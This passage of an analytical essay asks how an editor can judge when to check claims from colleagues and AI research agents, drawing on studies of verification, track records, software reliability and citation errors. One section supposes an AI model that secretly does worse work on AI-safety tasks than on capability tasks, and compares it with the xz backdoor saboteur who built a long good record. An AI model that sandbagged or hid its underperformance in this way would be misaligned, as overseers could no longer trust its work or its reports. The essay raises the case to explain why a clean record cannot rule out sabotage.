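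Of the seven models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the best choice least often, at 80.9 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol most often, at 99.0 per cent. These averages give equal weight to each of the 74 task designs behind the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three decisions right in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so at least one model could solve nearly all of the problems.

The other six models often paid for checks that weren't worth the price. In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, knowing that one of the two might later be replaced. In 32 of these, skipping the test was best because the information was worth less than the fee. The six models ran a total of 108 tests in those 32 scenarios, and 61 of those tests could not have lowered later costs at all. In 107 of the 108 cases, the model tested the partner who was certain to stay, which is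 understandable because what it learned about that partner would stay relevant.

In one scenario, an archive team could test a junior source for a fee of 0.30. The test would lower expected later costs by only 0.046, so buying it raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash then saw the source succeed and made the best choice at every later step, so anyone judging only by the outcome would have missed the mistake.

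Some models also skipped tests that were worth running. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was best. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the right test in 38 of those 42, but it also ran a needless test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it should have skipped testing. Both rates are about 90%, so whether it tested had almost nothing to do with whether the test was worthwhile.

Models can also learn about a partner by giving them work. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a shipping route. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices enough to lower the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios, learning of this kind justified a higher initial cost, but Claude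 Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving in all 15 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 14. Yet when seven matched scenarios offered the same sort of information through a paid audit, Claude Sonnet 5 bought it every time.

Much of the models' difficulty seems to lie in using probabilities to make decisions, rather than in estimating them. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities at each step in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. The setting is also easier than most real work, because the models knew every cost and how each partner behaved, while the editor has to guess all five quantities in her formula.

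### When the checker works for someone else

Chu and Huang's models minimised a single set of costs, set by the task, but an employee who checks work for an institution has costs of their own. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone or delegate it to an AI system and then decide how hard to check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task from scratch.

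Let *x* be the probability that the worker delegates. The worker gets the task right with probability *w* and the AI system with probability *a*. The detection rate *d* now depends on how much effort the worker puts into checking, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. The task succeeds with probability

(1 − *x*)*w* + *xa* + *x*(1 − *a*)*dw*

The first term covers tasks the worker does alone, and the second covers tasks the AI system gets right. The last covers tasks the system gets wrong and the worker catches and redoes correctly. If the worker delegates without checking, *d* is zero and the success rate is *a*.

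The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the effort of working, checking and redoing. The institution gains and loses more than the worker but bears only part of the effort. In the paper's illustration, *w* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.65. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and counts the worker's effort at 30 per cent. The table uses these figures for four workers who differ in how much effort the task takes them and how well they spot the system's errors.

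| Effort of doing the task | Most errors the worker could catch | Worker's best choice | Chance of success | Change for the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 17% | Do it alone | 75% | None |
| 1.5 | 17% | Delegate, no checking | 65% | −2.15 |
| 1.3 | 33% | Delegate, catch 21% | 71% | −0.95 |
| 1.3 | 67% | Delegate, catch 61% | 81% | +1.61 |

The first two workers are almost the same. Before counting effort, doing the task alone is worth 4.5 to either of them, and delegating without checking is worth 3.1. For one worker, subtracting 1.3 for the effort of working alone leaves 3.2, so working alone is better. For the other, subtracting 1.5 leaves 3.0, so delegating is better by 0.1, but the institution loses 2.15 as a result. This worker chooses to delegate without being mistaken about the AI system or biased in its favour.

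Workers jump from doing every task to doing none because, for a given level of checking, their payoff changes linearly with *x*. If delegating a little makes them better off, delegating everything makes them better off still. This is a strong assumption, since people often hand over part of a job. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of it, and the change becomes gradual. The more important result is that the institution can still lose.

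The worker in the third row is a better checker than the one in the first but does more harm. This worker delegates because they can catch a third of the errors, but they stop at 21 per cent because more effort wouldn't benefit them. A more capable AI system can have a similar effect. If *a* rises from 0.65 to 0.70, the worker in the first row also begins to delegate without checking, and the institution ends up 0.91 worse off than when that worker did the task alone. Only the worker in the last row checks well enough for delegation to help both the worker and the institution.

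Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 per cent of cases, and the AI system did so in 36.8 per cent. With the system's help, the clinician matched them in 39.5 per cent of cases and took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the system's errors. One clinician and 38 cases are too few to confirm the model, and they do not present the data as a test of it. Still, someone judged mainly on speed might well prefer the faster but less accurate way of working.

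The institution can narrow the gap by rewarding checking when it can observe it. In the model, even a small payment for checking effort leads more workers to check and shrinks the range of workers whose delegation does harm. Deadlines can have the opposite effect, because when there is too little time to do the task alone, some workers who would have avoided the AI system delegate to it and check nothing. The editor's publisher may face both problems this evening, since a printed error harms the newspaper more than it harms the editor, and she could not research forty claims herself before the presses start.

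### What checking does to a colleague

So far *c* has covered only time and money, but checking a person can also change how that person works. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experiment in which one player, the principal, could impose a minimum level of performance on another, the agent, before the agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed the minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. This fits Frost-Arnold's point about heavily monitored scientists, but a minimum requirement differs somewhat from a check because it removes options in advance. An editor who looks up five claims afterwards leaves her colleague free to work as he likes.

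A closer case is the client who asks for a second opinion. Spassova and Palmeira (2026), in *Offended by the algorithm*, studied how advisers react when a client also consults an AI system. They ran four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants, according to Setionago (2026) in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*. Participants in the first experiment had worked as advisers, and those in the other three imagined being advisers. In one scenario, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, a travel agent spends an hour helping a client plan a trip, but the client books it through another agent, who is human for half the participants and an AI for the other half. A few months later, the client comes back to plan a new trip.

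Participants were less willing to spend time on the client who had consulted the AI agent. Across the four experiments, advisers reacted worse to a client who had consulted AI than to one who had consulted another person, and they rated the client who used AI as less competent and less warm. This happened even when the client had used AI only for background information. Spassova and Palmeira attribute the reaction to advisers feeling insulted at being compared with AI, which they consider much worse than themselves. The experiments all used imagined situations. Spassova expects the effect to be weaker where adviser and client have worked together for a long time, as the editor and her colleague have.

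Spassova recommends that clients keep quiet about having consulted AI, at least for now, but this avoids offence only as long as the adviser doesn't find out. It is safer for the editor to spot-check everyone's work openly and routinely, because a colleague then has less reason to take a check personally.

Even a small effect on a colleague's work could outweigh what a check saves. Suppose he is right 98 per cent of the time, but takes a little less care after an insulting check and is then right 97 per cent of the time. He has dropped just below the threshold of 97.2 per cent, so the editor now has good reason to check him. Her expected cost per claim rises from 20 to 28.4, an increase of 840 over the next hundred claims. These numbers are invented, and Spassova and Palmeira measured willingness to work with a client, not accuracy. A colleague who expects a check may also take more care.

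None of this applies directly to the agent. It has no working relationship with the editor to damage, and its next memo will not be worse because she looked up five claims in the last one. The same harm can still occur when people are involved, though. If a colleague ran the agent and put his name to the memo, checking the memo means checking him. And if the editor uses an AI tool to check a memo that her colleague wrote himself, the check may take almost no time but still be the kind that the advisers resented most.

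If checking the agent really loses no goodwill, she may have reason to check its work but not a colleague's, even when both are equally reliable. Suppose each is right 95 per cent of the time, and checking either takes time she values at 20, but checking the colleague also loses goodwill she values at 20. She should check a claim when its probability of being right is below a threshold, which is 0.972 for the agent and about 0.944 for the colleague. She should therefore check the agent's claim and print the colleague's unchecked.

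## What a record of past success shows

Deciding whether to check the agent or the colleague takes an estimate of how often each is right, and the editor's best evidence for that is usually how earlier work turned out. Suppose she has looked up 30 of her colleague's claims over the years and all 30 were correct. She can't conclude that he is never wrong. But if she had no idea beforehand how good he was, so that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that his next claim is correct. After *s* correct claims out of *n*, it is

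(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For 30 out of 30 it gives 31/32, or about 0.969, which is just below the 0.972 at which the editor could stop checking ordinary claims. Thirty-five flawless claims would take her past it. For a claim that would cost 10,000 if it were wrong, she would need 395. A single error sets the record back a long way, because she would then need 71 claims with one error among them to reach 0.972. (People often react to a single error quite differently from this.)

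The rule's weakness is its starting assumption. With no record, it gives a claim a one-half chance of being correct, which is too low for a professional researcher. The editor might instead start as if she had seen 49 correct claims out of 50, perhaps because measured error rates for similar work are about 2%. Thirty correct claims from the researcher would then raise her estimate from 0.98 to 79/80, or about 0.988. That estimate is better if 49 out of 50 is right, but that figure comes from other people's records, not his.

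### Three divided by *n*

The editor may also want to know how high her colleague's error rate could be despite a flawless record. A source with error rate *e* makes no errors in *n* cases with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would produce a flawless record at least 5 per cent of the time is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. After 30 flawless cases, the error rate may still be as high as about 10 per cent, and after 300, about 1 per cent. The record is too short to rule out such a rate, but this doesn't mean the rate is likely.

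Both calculations assume that she would have noticed any error. If her checks find only a share *d* of the errors, the record puts a bound only on *e* × *d*, the rate of errors she can find, and the bound on *e* rises to about 3/(*nd*). If she finds no errors in a hundred items and *d* is 0.3, the error rate could still be about 10 per cent. At that rate the hundred items would contain about ten errors, and her checks would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time.

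| Cases with no error found | Laplace's estimate of the error rate | Upper bound if checks find every error | Upper bound if checks find 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% | 86% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Records in ordinary working life are often much weaker than they look. If the agent has written ten memos of forty claims and the editor has checked five claims in each, she has a record of 50 claims, not 400. With her detection rate of 0.8, finding no errors in those 50 is compatible with an error rate as high as about 7 per cent. The absence of complaints about the other claims is weak evidence too. If readers report one in fifty errors, 400 printed claims without a complaint are compatible with an error rate of about 37 per cent.

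The chance of at least one error also grows with the length of a task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes twenty steps correctly only about 82 per cent of the time. A colleague who gets each claim right 99 per cent of the time writes a forty-claim memo without errors about 67 per cent of the time. To complete twenty steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.74 per cent of the time, and a user would need to see about 1,170 steps without an error to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence.

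Errors often cluster in a few hard tasks, and agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps can overstate a task's risk of failure. Counting whole tasks is safer because it requires no assumptions about how the steps fail. Twelve hundred flawless steps, for example, make up sixty flawless twenty-step tasks. Under the rule of three, the failure rate per task is at most about 5 per cent, whether one counts steps or tasks.

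### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants have thought hard about flawless records, because a single failure in these systems can be catastrophic. Civil aviation rules require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in any one critical system, and each aircraft has many.

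Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could show about such a requirement. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, and the software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). The software therefore has an even chance of running as long again. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer needs to have already seen a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years to reach that total. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same answer for the editor, since after 30 flawless claims the chance that the next 30 are all correct is 31/61, or 51 per cent.

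Finding and fixing errors brings diminishing returns. In test data from one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of use.

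Littlewood and Strigini concluded that strong confidence in extreme reliability has to come mostly from something other than the test record. An observer who can test for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million more without failure must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the system will achieve this. Good development methods, proofs and backup systems all add some support, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In a 2011 newsletter article looking back on this work, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini maintained this conclusion but denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate. They also noted that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about whether a test can recognise a failure now matter more, because a test that can't will produce a perfect record however long it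 runs.

An assessor who brings prior confidence to a record must quantify and justify it. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as an 82 per cent chance that the system has no dangerous fault, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to self-driving vehicles. An assessor who starts at 82 per cent can be 95 per cent confident that a system with a flawless record will run for as long again without an accident. The same confidence requires a starting figure of 92 per cent for a period five times as long as the record, and 50 per cent for a period a fifth as long.

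The worst case in this calculation is a system with roughly an even chance of having got through the record by luck, rather than a terrible system, which would have failed already, or a nearly perfect one. The method therefore suits decisions about extending use a little at a time, with each clean period supporting the next. But the confidence runs out sooner when use increases. With a fixed number of vehicles and a starting confidence of 92 per cent, one clean year supports about five more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, a clean year supports only about another year and a half. Similarly, if an editor goes from taking one memo an evening from her agent to taking ten, the agent's past record supports a shorter period of use.

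Prior confidence can also shorten the record that an assessor needs. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill no more people per mile than the average American driver. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the average driver. But Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a system for general road vehicles has no fault. Such confidence also seems hard to justify for a language model that writes research memos, though it might be reasonable for a ten-line program that adds up a column of figures.

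Unlike the aviation regulator, the editor can tolerate an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent on most claims. A few hundred well-checked cases can support the conclusion that an agent's error rate is that low, but they can't show that the agent will never invent a criminal conviction.

### The eclipse of 2130

Counting an expert's past successes requires knowing which earlier claims were correct. Dates and sums of money are easy to check, but a layperson seems unable to check a physicist's claims. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five sources of evidence that might help a novice choose between two experts who disagree.

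She can watch the experts argue and see whether one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, though a well-coached debater may do this without knowing more. She can count how many other experts agree with each side. She can look at how others have assessed the experts, including through degrees and accreditation. She can ask what each expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Finally, she can look at the experts' track records, which he thinks may be the best evidence.

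Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's track record without sharing the expert's knowledge, because a statement she can't assess at one time may be easy for her to check at another. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognize this without learning any astronomy. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether it runs after a repair. Luck is a poor explanation for success when there were thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor chooses one medicine from all those available.

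Goldman admits that a juror can't research the witnesses' past predictions. But verified experts can help, because it is reasonable to expect some competence from the people they have trained and the people they recommend. A biologist who has a good doctorate but no record of her own benefits from this kind of inference when she joins a laboratory.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that using Goldman's criteria well takes the expertise that novices lack. A driver whose new brake pads work can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, the driver would have to compare many mechanics and allow for how and where their customers drive. In public disputes, the experts often disagree about what counts as success. Economists and epidemiologists argued over whether lockdowns during the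 COVID-19 pandemic did more good than harm, and the past record couldn't settle the matter because they disagreed about that too. Where a track record is easy to read, Levy thinks the dispute usually ends quickly: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". On his view, people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones, so people who start out trusting the wrong sources will come to trust more of them.

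Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, add that Goldman assumes novices are competent and unbiased. Psychological research they review suggests that people do weigh a source's past performance, its access to information and its agreement with others, much as Goldman recommends. But whole groups systematically depart from this, for instance when they follow opponents of established science.

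Levy's objection is convincing for long-running public controversies, which are the cases he mainly has in mind. It has much less force for the editor's memo. She can look up the date of a court ruling without being a lawyer, and after 300 such checks she has a record of the agent's accuracy that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. His objection does apply when a claim calls for judgement. If the agent reports that a witness was not credible, or that a study was badly designed, its earlier verdicts of that kind have probably never been tested against anything she could observe for herself, so even a thousand of them may not amount to a track record.

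### Lucky starts

Even a complete and correctly scored record can mislead people who act on it too soon. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists who try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and predicts the next toss, and all of them can see exactly how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version the scientists rely only on their own tosses, while in another they also move their opinions towards those of the colleagues with the best records.

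Averaged over 600 runs, the community that used the records ended up with less accurate beliefs and became worse at recognising which of its members were accurate. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records through luck, and the others copied them. Once everyone held similar opinions, their records looked similar too, so later tosses did little to expose the mistake. Making everyone wait until the 51st round before listening to anyone helped most. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped less, because they sometimes listened to people who were bad at the task.

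The model is very simple, but early luck matters whenever someone compares many sources and keeps the one with the best record. Suppose the editor tests twenty AI tools on ten claims each, and every tool is wrong one time in five. There is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one tool gets all ten right. If she picks that tool for its perfect score, she has learned almost nothing about it and should test it again on new claims.

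### Similar to what?

A record predicts the next case only if the next case resembles the ones in it. Statisticians use the term "reference class" for a set of past cases treated as similar. For software, Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building the computers that control an aircraft in flight. If the two are similar enough, Laplace's rule applies, and a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an 11/12 chance of succeeding again. If they aren't, a regulator may learn very little from the ten successes.

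The editor has the same problem within a single memo. Suppose she has checked 300 claims from her agent. All 270 dates and sums were right, but only 24 of the 30 quotations were. The agent's overall record is 98 per cent, which is above her threshold. If the next memo consists of twenty dates and twenty quotations, she should expect about four errors, although she would expect fewer than one based on the overall record. Dividing the record into finer classes solves this but leaves fewer cases in each. If three of the quotations came from court transcripts and all three were right, Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 4/5 that the next one will be right.

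When a person's record has gaps, someone relying on it can partly fill them from general experience with people. Somebody who reads company accounts well can probably also read a contract, and will probably say so if he can't. AI systems' abilities are more uneven, and tasks that look alike to a person may not be alike for a model. In Chu and Huang's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 reliably paid for useful audits but rarely assigned work to get the same sort of information. A person who had seen only how it handled audits would have had no reason to expect it to neglect the other method.

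Conditions can change while the task stays the same. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, used a guidance unit that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different path, which produced a number too large for the unit's software to handle, and the rocket destroyed itself. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the failure as an example of the mistaken belief that a new environment is no harder on a system than the old one.

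### The new version

An AI company can replace the model behind the editor's agent overnight, and the agent may look the same the next day. She would probably assume that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much an assessor can safely infer from such an assumption. Let the old version's error rate be *e* and the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse be *c*. Before anyone has tested the new version, its expected error rate could be as high as

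1 − (1 − *e*)*c*

If the old version had a known error rate of 1 per cent, and a user is 95 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, the chance of an error on a given task could be as high as about 6 per cent. This bound is extreme because it assumes that the remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the new version is always wrong, which a few tests would rule out. It still shows that a small doubt about whether the new version is as good can make the old record much less reassuring.

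An assessor can also be too optimistic even if the new version is certain to be no worse, because a clean record can deserve less weight once the obvious errors have been removed. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to be wrong half the time. Fifty flawless cases would almost prove that it was perfect. Now suppose the developers remove most of the fault, if there was one, so that the new version is either perfect or wrong 2 per cent of the time. The new version is at least as good as the old one, but a system with a 2 per cent error rate gets through fifty cases without an error about 36 per cent of the time. After fifty flawless cases from the new version, there is still about a 27 per cent chance that it has the fault.

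Forecasting shows unusually clearly how fast an AI record can go out of date, because people and programs answer the same questions and all their answers can eventually be checked against what happened. It comes as close as anything to Goldman's eclipse example. Suppose a team of professional forecasters beats a team of AI forecasters by a wide margin one spring, and a year later the two teams are level on a new set of questions.

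Someone who had studied only the first contest and concluded that professionals were clearly better would have been right then but wrong a year later. They would have relied on AI too little, because an old record can understate current ability as well as overstate it. The second AI team may not have consisted of the same programs as the first. If so, the comparison is better evidence about AI forecasters as a class than about any one program. It is still relevant to an editor choosing a tool, because the available products change too.

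Rapid improvement also keeps records short. The editor's checks find 80 per cent of errors, so she would need to check about 375 claims and find no errors to show at 95 per cent confidence that her agent's error rate is below 1 per cent. At five checks an evening, that takes 75 evenings, or fifteen working weeks, and the company may well have released a new model by then. Her colleague also changes, but gradually, and she would usually hear about it.

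### A thousand copies

Many people can use the same model at once, so its record can grow much faster than a person's. If a thousand editors use the same version for similar work, and each checks one claim and shares the result, together they learn as much about the model as one editor who checks a thousand claims.

The copies share their errors as well. If one copy misreads a certain kind of table, so will the rest, and every newspaper that uses the agent may print the same mistake on the same day. The average error rate is no higher than with a thousand different researchers, but the errors occur together. An editor who asks a second copy to check the first may get the same wrong answer twice. Separate development doesn't remove the problem entirely. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs made failures rarer,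 but much less so than if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Goldman points out that a second source's agreement supports a claim only if that source is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, hearing the followers gives the novice no further evidence, even if every follower is as reliable as the guru.

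Suppose the editor thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and asks an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the agent confirms the claim, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is true. If an independent and equally accurate source also confirms it, the odds rise to 81 to 1. Confirmation from a copy that always gives the same answer as the first agent leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Copies of a language model don't always agree, because their output is partly random. If a second copy repeats the first's answer 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong, its agreement raises the odds only to about 10.7 to 1. A less accurate source that makes different mistakes may be more useful as a second opinion than another copy.

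### When the good record has a purpose

The errors considered so far have been accidents, equally likely whether or not anyone was looking and whatever the work was for. The quality of a source's work could also depend on its purpose. Suppose an AI model attempts matched sets of coding tasks. It completes 10 per cent of those presented as research on AI safety and 16 per cent of those presented as research on making AI more capable, and it doesn't tell its users that it is doing worse work on the safety tasks. An earlier model from the same company had shown no gap.

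Both ways of extending a record would fail here. A team that had measured the new model only on capabilities research would expect too much of it on safety research, even though the coding was equally hard. A team that had tested the earlier model on both would see no reason to test its successor separately. Low scores alone would not reveal the problem, because a model that completes one item in ten might just be facing difficult work. Detecting the difference would require matched tasks, and even then the gap alone would not show that the model was following a long-term plan.

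The xz case shows that someone with a long-term plan can do useful work for years before causing harm. xz is a data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. Jia Tan kept supplying them while other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was working too slowly. By 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden backdoor, which could have let an attacker run commands on a great many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it the following month because remote logins to a computer he was testing took about half a second longer than they should have. Most Linux users had not yet received the new version.

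Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether Jia Tan planned the attack from the start. If so, the years of good work were part of the attack, because Jia Tan needed a good record to get control of the code.

A simple calculation shows why Collin could not have detected the danger from the record. Of 1,000 hypothetical contributors who want to join a project, 900 are honest and careful, 90 are careless and make an error in one task out of ten, and 10 are saboteurs who will do perfect work until they have the access they want. After 100 tasks, practically none of the careless contributors still have a flawless record, but all 900 honest ones and all 10 saboteurs do. A flawless record therefore rules out nearly all the risk from carelessness, but the odds of honesty against sabotage are still 90 to 1, and another thousand flawless tasks would not change them.

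Laplace's rule and the rule of three both fail in such a case, because they assume that the next task carries the same chance of an error as the earlier ones. A saboteur's chance of an error stays close to zero until the day it rises close to one. Good behaviour is evidence against sabotage only if a saboteur would have been less likely than an honest source to show it, for instance where cheating would have been useful and seemed safe. If the editor wants her record to cover this risk, she should look up some claims where a false answer would have benefited the source, choosing them in a way the source can't predict.

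## How often human and AI research and reporting go wrong

The editor would learn more about a source from a record of her own checks than from anyone else's figures, but that record takes months to build, and until then she has to start from other people's measurements. Her earlier starting point, 49 correct claims out of 50, is better than most published measurements of human or AI work. Those measurements are hard to compare because some count wrong claims, some count articles with at least one wrong claim, and some count only invented sources. The most useful ones measure people and AI systems doing the same job, but there are few of them.

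### 720 million trades

In a project called #fincap, 164 teams of finance researchers received the same record of 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index. Each team estimated the yearly change in six quantities. For *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the same instructions to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and collected 158 sets of estimates. The trades were confidential, so the agent saw only a description of the data. It wrote code, the researchers ran it on their own machines, and the agent revised it until it worked.

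Nobody knows the true answers. Huang, Menkveld and Yu use "AI error" for any departure from the spread of human results, without taking a position on whether the human teams or the AI agent was right. The table shows the estimates as the teams and the agent submitted them, in per cent per year.

| Quantity | Middle 80% of human teams | Middle 80% of AI runs | Most extreme human estimate | Most extreme AI estimate |
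|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −23.7 to 3.7 | −4.1 to 3.4 | 74,491 | 213 |
| Realized spread | −6.9 to 21.5 | −10.4 to 15.3 | −186,075 | 1,390 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.8 to −0.1 | −3.7 to −3.7 | −118 | −5.8 |
| Clients' realized spread | −6.7 to 20.4 | −9.3 to 6.8 | −6,275,383 | −96 |
| Clients' use of market orders | −1.6 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 120.0 | −453 | 981 |
| Clients' trading revenue | −192.1 to 56.5 | −2.6 to 8.9 | −8,255 | −42 |

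One human team reported that a trading cost had fallen by more than six million per cent a year, and no AI run produced an estimate close to that. The contrast is weaker away from the extremes. The middle 80 per cent of estimates covered a narrower range for AI runs than for human teams on five of the six quantities, but the middle half was narrower on only three.

The AI runs' results agreed largely because the runs used the same methods. Huang, Menkveld and Yu give details for two of the quantities, market efficiency and clients' share of volume. For both, all 158 runs fitted a trend line to the quantity itself, while about six in ten human teams averaged its relative changes from one period to the next. No run removed or capped outliers, though about a third of the human teams did, and no run dropped the opening and closing minutes of trading, though up to a quarter of the teams did. Three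 other OpenAI models used similar methods.

These choices also explain most of the lack of extreme estimates in the AI runs. Around a third of the human teams worked with daily figures, which the AI runs almost never did. A team that averages daily relative changes has to scale the result up to a year, and Huang, Menkveld and Yu argue that compounding short-term averages understates the change over the whole period. A year has about 250 trading days, so a small daily bias can become very large. An estimated fall can exceed 100 per cent because some of these quantities can be close to zero or negative. They regard the AI runs' avoidance of this problem as a benevolent error because it removes a human bias. In a post also titled *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld writes, "You can tell it's AI. No left tail." The comment refers to a plot of estimates recomputed along a set of standard analysis paths, but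 the human teams' submitted estimates in the table have the same long tail.

Agreement among repeated AI runs is weak evidence that they were right, because it mostly reflects what GPT-5.2 does by default. In the recomputed estimates, where only the main choices could differ, the median for market efficiency was a rise of 3.5 per cent a year for the AI runs and a fall of 4.8 per cent for the human teams. Poor work by some of the human teams does not seem to explain the difference, because the eight teams with the best credentials, code and peer reviews had medians close to those of all 164.

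The extreme estimates for clients' use of market orders came from the AI runs. About a tenth of those runs reported growth of 120 per cent a year or more. These estimates can't be right, because the quantity is a fraction of trades, and a fraction that more than doubles every year soon exceeds one. The standard choices don't explain them, since every AI estimate in the recomputed version fell between −1.1 and −0.1 per cent. Something else in the code, perhaps a mistake, must have produced the extremes.

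A second comparison of people and AI covers investment research. According to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a software vendor's post, JPMorganChase researchers compared 100 reports by professional analysts on 25 large American companies with reports on the same companies by four AI research agents. The professionals averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale, ahead of Google's Gemini. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the gap may have closed since. A quality score is also weak evidence of how many facts were wrong.

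### Sources that don't support the claim

Scientists often cite a paper for something it does not say, a mistake known as a quotation error. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations in medical journals, Baethge and Jergas found that 16.9 per cent were wrong, about half of them seriously, and that the rate had not improved over time. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, published in 2020, reports a rate of 25 per cent in a random sample of 250 citations from high-impact journals. The measured rate depends a good deal on who counts and how strictly. In a 2008 review summarised in *Citation accuracy*, the median was 20 per cent, but rates in individual studies ranged from zero to half. Mistakes in the reference itself, such as a misspelt name or a wrong page number, had a median rate of 38 per cent, though most of those delayed a reader by only a few minutes.

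In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the sources cited by AI research agents. They had 14 models write reports on questions that required searching the web, then fetched every page the reports cited. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. The cited page supported the claim less often, in 39 per cent of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

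The models probably did worse than the scientists, at 23 to 61 per cent against 17 per cent, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Another AI model judged whether each page supported each claim, and it counted unclear cases as unsupported. The software also attached a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the citation may never have been meant to cover. And journal articles have been through peer review, while the agents' reports were first drafts. The figures are also out of date, since developers have replaced the newest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

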